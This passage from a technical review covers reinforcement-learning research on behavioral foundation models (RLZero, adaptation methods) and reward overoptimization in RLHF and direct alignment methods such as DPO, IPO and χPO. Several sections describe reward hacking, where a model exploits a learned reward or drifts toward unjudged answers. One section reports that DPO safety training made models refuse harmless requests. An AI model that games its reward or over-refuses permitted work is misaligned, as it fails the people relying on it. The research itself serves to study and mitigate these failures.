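Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero and GenRL, which trains a new policy for each prompt, on 25 prompts across four simulated bodies, with five runs per prompt. The language model GPT-4o compared each result with that of a base policy trained on a reward that measures how well single images fit the prompt. RLZero won 83.2% of its comparisons and GenRL won 76.8%. The difference is eight wins in 125, which could be due to chance, and the researchers did not compare the two methods directly. RLZero was clearly faster,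 taking about 25 seconds per prompt compared with three to five hours for GenRL.

RLZero can skip its first step when given a real video. From clips that included a karate kick, a ballet pose and a cat doing a handstand, it produced matching behaviour in a 3D humanoid and won every comparison with SMODICE. With a 2D figure, it won 80% of comparisons overall, but only two of five for a backflip position and one of five for a yoga pose.

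The failures are easy to trace because a person can look at the intermediate frames. The small video model could not show some actions, such as a kick by the two-legged walker. Image matching sometimes relied on the background or matched the walker's head to its legs. Mapping the text straight to z avoids both steps but lowered the win rate on the walker from 91.4% to 65.7%.

Sikchi (2024) called reward "an inconvenient and easily hackable form of task specification" when he announced RLZero on Bluesky on 11 December 2024. An agent hacks a reward when it collects the reward without doing what the designer intended. For example, a coffee robot rewarded for every cup it sets down could keep lifting and replacing the same one. *RLZero* argues that imitating a clip avoids this, since only one pattern of behaviour matches the clip. The method still computes a reward internally from the retrieved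 frames, but people don't have to write that reward and can check the clip before the robot moves. The experiments compared the quality of behaviour and did not measure how often each method led to hacking.

### Improving the first guess

The policy a foundation model returns is often mediocre. If no feature records the tilt of the tray, least squares drops that part of the reward. The recorded data may also contain few of the states that matter for the task. *Fast Adaptation* examines whether the model already contains a better policy under a different z, and whether a few trials are enough to find it. Searching over z means adjusting a few hundred numbers rather than the millions of weights in the policy network.

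Sikchi and colleagues proposed two ways to search. ReLA keeps the model's value estimate fixed and trains a small network to estimate the value of whatever the features missed. It then moves z in the direction that raises the sum of the two estimates. LoLA draws several versions of z around the current one, runs each from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, and shifts towards those that did best. Like LOOP, it adds a value estimate for everything after the last step. With γ = 0.98, that estimate has a weight of only 0.13 after 100 steps or 0.006 after 250, and it helped only marginally.

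The tests covered four foundation models and 64 tasks, 45 of them for a humanoid. Returns rose by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes. ReLA's performance often dropped before it improved, mainly on a navigation task, because its new network had been trained on too little data. LoLA improved steadily, but it requires resetting the robot to arbitrary earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in the real world. Retraining the whole policy network reduced performance much more at first, and on the humanoid it erased the pretrained skills within a few steps.

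### What later work found

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) examines the features these models use to represent states. Its method, RLDP, learns features by predicting those of the next few states. On its own, this made the features of different states increasingly alike, which narrows the range of rewards they can express, so the researchers added a penalty for similarity. Over 16 control tasks, RLDP averaged 586 points, compared with 576 and 580 for two more complicated methods and 170 for random features.

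RLDP's advantage was clearer on data that cover few situations, where it beat the earlier methods on five of six datasets. Those methods learn features by estimating where a policy will go, which involves actions the data may not contain. As in the earlier example of the full-speed corner, estimates for such actions can be wrong, but here the errors damage the features as well as the values. When Jajoo and colleagues added such estimates to feature learning, the policies got worse.

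Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, blame the way these models find z. Suppose 10 of 10,000 recorded states have a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Predicting 0 everywhere gives a mean squared error of just 0.001, yet it tells the robot nothing. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, averaged over five kinds of features, the success rates were:

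| Method | Trial episodes per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 28.7% |
| ReLA | 20 | 20.8% |
| LoLA | 20 | 27.7% |
| BLS | 0 | 35.1% |

Adaptation therefore made the first guess worse on average, and much worse with ReLA. Twenty episodes may contain too few rewards to learn from, though Tu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The result limits the earlier finding of quick gains to tasks with more frequent feedback. BLS also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with frequent rewards, though usually by less.

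For some tasks, no choice of z produces the right behaviour. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, studied the type of foundation model that RLZero used for its text prompts. They showed that it may contain only deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same state. Such policies are enough to maximize any ordinary reward, but a robot that should explore two corridors equally has to choose between them at random, and the model may have no policy that does so. They instead train policies with a bonus for randomness and search among them for each new task. The limitation also matters for imitation, because RLZero is designed to match how often a clip shows each state, which a deterministic policy can't always do.

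## Overoptimization in direct alignment: the 2024 study and later tests

When a language model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, the data can't correct its mistakes about answers nobody judged. A robot trained on a log has the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues studied how this affects direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. They built on an earlier measurement of overoptimization in RLHF.

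### Overoptimization in RLHF

Tracking true quality during training takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train and test smaller reward models. When they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

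Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gold score closely followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d) with reinforcement learning

R(d) = d (a − b d) with best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one

The constants a and b set how fast quality rises at first and how soon it turns down. Both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. They chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. Adding a KL penalty made reinforcement learning stop earlier on the same curve, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

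The usual explanation for overoptimization is that the reward model overrates some of the new answers produced during reinforcement learning. Direct alignment seemed exempt because it has no separate reward model to exploit and produces no new answers during training.

### From two stages to one loss

The best policy for RLHF with a KL penalty has the same form as LOOP's distribution over plans. For a prompt x and an answer y, it is

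π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. Engineers can therefore skip the reward model and train the policy on each pair with the loss g(u), where u is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The three algorithms in the 2024 study differ only in g:

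| Algorithm | g(u) | Loss at u = 0 | At u = 1 | At u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(u) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (u − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With DPO, widening the gap u always lowers the loss. SLiC's loss stops falling once u reaches 1, and IPO's loss rises when u goes above 1. The smaller β is, the further the model must move to reach u = 1. At β = 0.5, it must multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e², about 7. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, so a small β normally means a large KL budget.

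### What the 2024 study found

Sikchi and four coauthors share equal credit for the study, and a dice roll decided the order of their names. The team used Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They did this for all 63 combinations of three losses, seven values of β and three model sizes. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the pattern across runs is stronger evidence than any single result.

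With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with wide KL budgets did best after about a quarter of the epoch (some 23,000 pairs) and got worse as the divergence kept growing. These models declined before they had been trained on any pair twice, so repeated data can't be the cause.

Overoptimization was worst in the smallest model. At the same β, it moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones did, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized less, and with IPO its win rate declined little or not at all. IPO also generally kept KL divergence lower. The paper relates this to earlier findings, including one from Sikchi's ranking game work, that a fixed margin stabilizes training.

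Gao and colleagues held the reward model fixed when they compared policy sizes in RLHF, and a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. In direct alignment, one network supplies both the policy and the implicit reward, so enlarging it improves both. This may explain why the effect of size seems to differ between the two methods, since larger reward models did give better results in RLHF.

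Preference datasets often favour long answers, so length was an obvious possible cause of overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues retrained the 2.8B model with a length correction. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the model still overoptimized, perhaps even more. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that correcting one bias in RLHF can also shift optimization pressure to another. Their length penalty shortened a Llama model's answers but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

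Engineers would like to detect the decline without generating and judging new answers. One candidate measure is the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the preferred answer in a pair higher. Accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate with DPO and SLiC. The relation was weak with IPO and disappeared when the researchers compared models of the same size. Training loss was no better at predicting the win rate.

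Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives one reason why DPO's loss is hard to interpret. The loss depends on β multiplied by the change in log-odds, so runs with different β can have nearly identical losses while their KL divergences differ several-fold. Kruzhilov also shows that lowering β doesn't always increase the divergence, because a small β shrinks each training update. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, a very small β leaves the model close to where it started. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01, peaked at 0.83 at β = 0.002, and fell at smaller values. The curves in the 2024 study use measured KL divergence, so they don't depend on β being a reliable control.

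In November 2024 the researchers added tests of DPO and SLiC on another model, Gemma 2 2B, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The trends were similar. The researchers did not run RLHF themselves, so they inferred the resemblance to RLHF from the shape of the curves.

### Does the scaling law hold?

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula, d (a − b log d), to their results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data therefore support d as the measure of distance but give little reason to prefer the logarithmic formula to the quadratic in d.

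"Scaling law" is also too strong a term for this fit, which describes finished runs at three model sizes, whereas Gao and colleagues used their formulas to predict results they had not yet seen.

### Why probability can move to unseen answers

The proposed cause is that the loss depends only on gaps between answers in the data, a weakness that CPL's regularizer was meant to reduce. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. One judge prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody judges y3. DPO's loss is lowest when y1 and y2 are equally likely. The reference model already meets this condition, but so do the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), and a model with the latter gives the unjudged answer 90% of the time. Although DPO was derived from an objective with a KL penalty, nothing in this loss discourages the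 move from the reference to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9).

This can happen even when the judges agree. If the only judgement is that y1 beats y2, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.06, 0.02, 0.92) have the same loss under all three algorithms, because y1 is three times as likely as y2 in both.

The paper generalizes the example with a proposition adapted from the CPL paper. If every prompt has an answer outside the data, and the probabilities of judged answers can change without altering any gap the loss measures, then the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen answers. By contrast, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when every answer has some chance of appearing in the comparisons, though real datasets contain only a tiny share of possible answers.

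The proposition shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem in which a small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, each from three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference between two of those. With all three losses, the network often put much of its probability on a few sequences it had never been shown, and the preferred sequence could become less likely. Repeated DPO runs gave quite different results, which would be expected if many solutions are equally good. A single preference is an extreme case, which they chose to exaggerate the scarcity of data.

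In real language models, too, DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some of this is normal, because the reference model has usually just been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so almost any movement away from it lowers their average log-probability. In their experiments, the win rate improved as these probabilities began to fall and got worse only when they had fallen further.

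An appendix offers a more speculative explanation, which treats the language model as a value function over words. The value of an unfinished answer is then

V = β log (sum of exp(Q / β) over all possible next words)

where Q is the estimated value of continuing with each word. The sum includes words that never follow this text in the data. Suppose a recorded word has a Q of 0.6 and an unseen one is overestimated at 0.9. With β = 0.1, V is about 0.905, so the overestimate determines almost all of it. This is the error that raised the value of the café robot's full-speed corner, and the appendix cites *Dual RL* among its sources on the problem. It would explain why small values of β do most harm, but the study did not measure these errors in its language models.

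### Stronger penalties

Overoptimization might be unavoidable if the data don't cover most answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the algorithm is also a cause, because a KL penalty is too weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely as before. A penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows much faster for large changes, limits the factor to roughly 11. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the answer's probability relative to the reference model.

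In one of their examples, a model gives a plain answer 50% of the time, rare answers A and B 5% each, and a useless answer 40%. The plain answer is worth 0.5, A is worth 1, and B and the useless answer are worth 0, for an average of 0.3. If neither A nor B appears in the data, the learned reward may swap their values. With β = 0.1, the model trained with DPO then gives B 94% of the time, and the average falls to 0.03. The model trained with χPO gives the plain answer 72% of the time and B 26%, for an average of 0.36.

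Huang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, χPO does about as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, and they constructed cases in which DPO fails to do so at any β. The proof for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the network can represent the ideal policy. Even χPO can't learn that A is the best answer, because the data don't contain that information.

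Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also introduced SquaredPO, which in effect raises β for an answer as its probability falls. If a preferred answer becomes half as likely, its β doubles. They trained on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared each result with the starting model. The win rates in percent were:

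| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

The decline under DPO therefore also occurs in a newer and somewhat larger model. χPO slowed it and SquaredPO prevented it, but no method produced a model much better than the one it started from. Pipano and colleagues measured these win rates on one dataset and one model, with β at 0.01, a standard choice for DPO that lets the model move far from its starting point. Among preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

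Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, target the lost probability directly. Their ICML paper adds a penalty to the loss for each pair:

λ × (log [total probability of the two answers now / their total under the reference model])²

In the example with three answers, the reference model gives y1 and y2 a total probability of 2/3. With probabilities of (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), that total is 0.1 and the penalty is 3.6λ, compared with 0.16λ at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Because long answers have tiny probabilities, the method uses an average per token. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores rose by a relative 20% or more on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and by more than 9% on general benchmarks.

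Im and colleagues also found that a few word fragments account for much of the fall in probability. Under DPO, the fragment in an answer whose probability fell most typically became about 22,000 times less likely, while the probabilities of most fragments changed by a factor of 12 or less. This helps explain how a model can write better answers while the recorded answers become much less likely.

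### A different account of the cause

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) question whether missing data is a sufficient explanation, citing 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues. In those experiments, methods that sample new answers during training also overoptimized, but less, and gaps in the offline data could not convincingly explain the difference.

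Nguyen and colleagues emphasize the penalty instead. Near the reference model, part of the direct alignment loss acts like a KL penalty, but only if the training answers resemble what the model currently writes. As the model changes, its answers stop resembling the training answers and the penalty stops working. The two accounts are compatible, since both depend on the lack of data about the model's new answers, but this one suggests reweighting the existing data.

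Their method multiplies each pair's loss by the probability of both answers relative to the reference model, up to a cap. If both answers have become half as likely, the pair's loss is multiplied by a quarter. Pairs the model has moved away from lose influence, so training effectively stops on its own. On Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B and a small β, most competing methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data, much like the Pythia models. Reweighted DPO and χPO did not decline over two epochs. On Anthropic's conversations, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted model's answers to the dataset's 74.0% of the time, versus 71.1% for ordinary DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO scored higher, 6.9% to 6.3%.

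### Direct alignment in 2026

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared DPO and IPO for training models from several open families to refuse harmful requests. DPO made the models much safer, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. On Llama-3.1, quality collapsed at β = 0.01. IPO preserved helpfulness but improved safety only slightly, so its resistance to overoptimization may come partly from changing the model less.

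Cherednichenko and Klypa describe DPO-style training as common, and Kruzhilov calls DPO widely used. Im and colleagues write that developers still use direct alignment successfully, though the Llama 3 and OLMo reports they cite date from 2024. These descriptions fit research and open models best. The leading companies disclose little about how they train for safety, so it is unclear how much they still rely on direct alignment.
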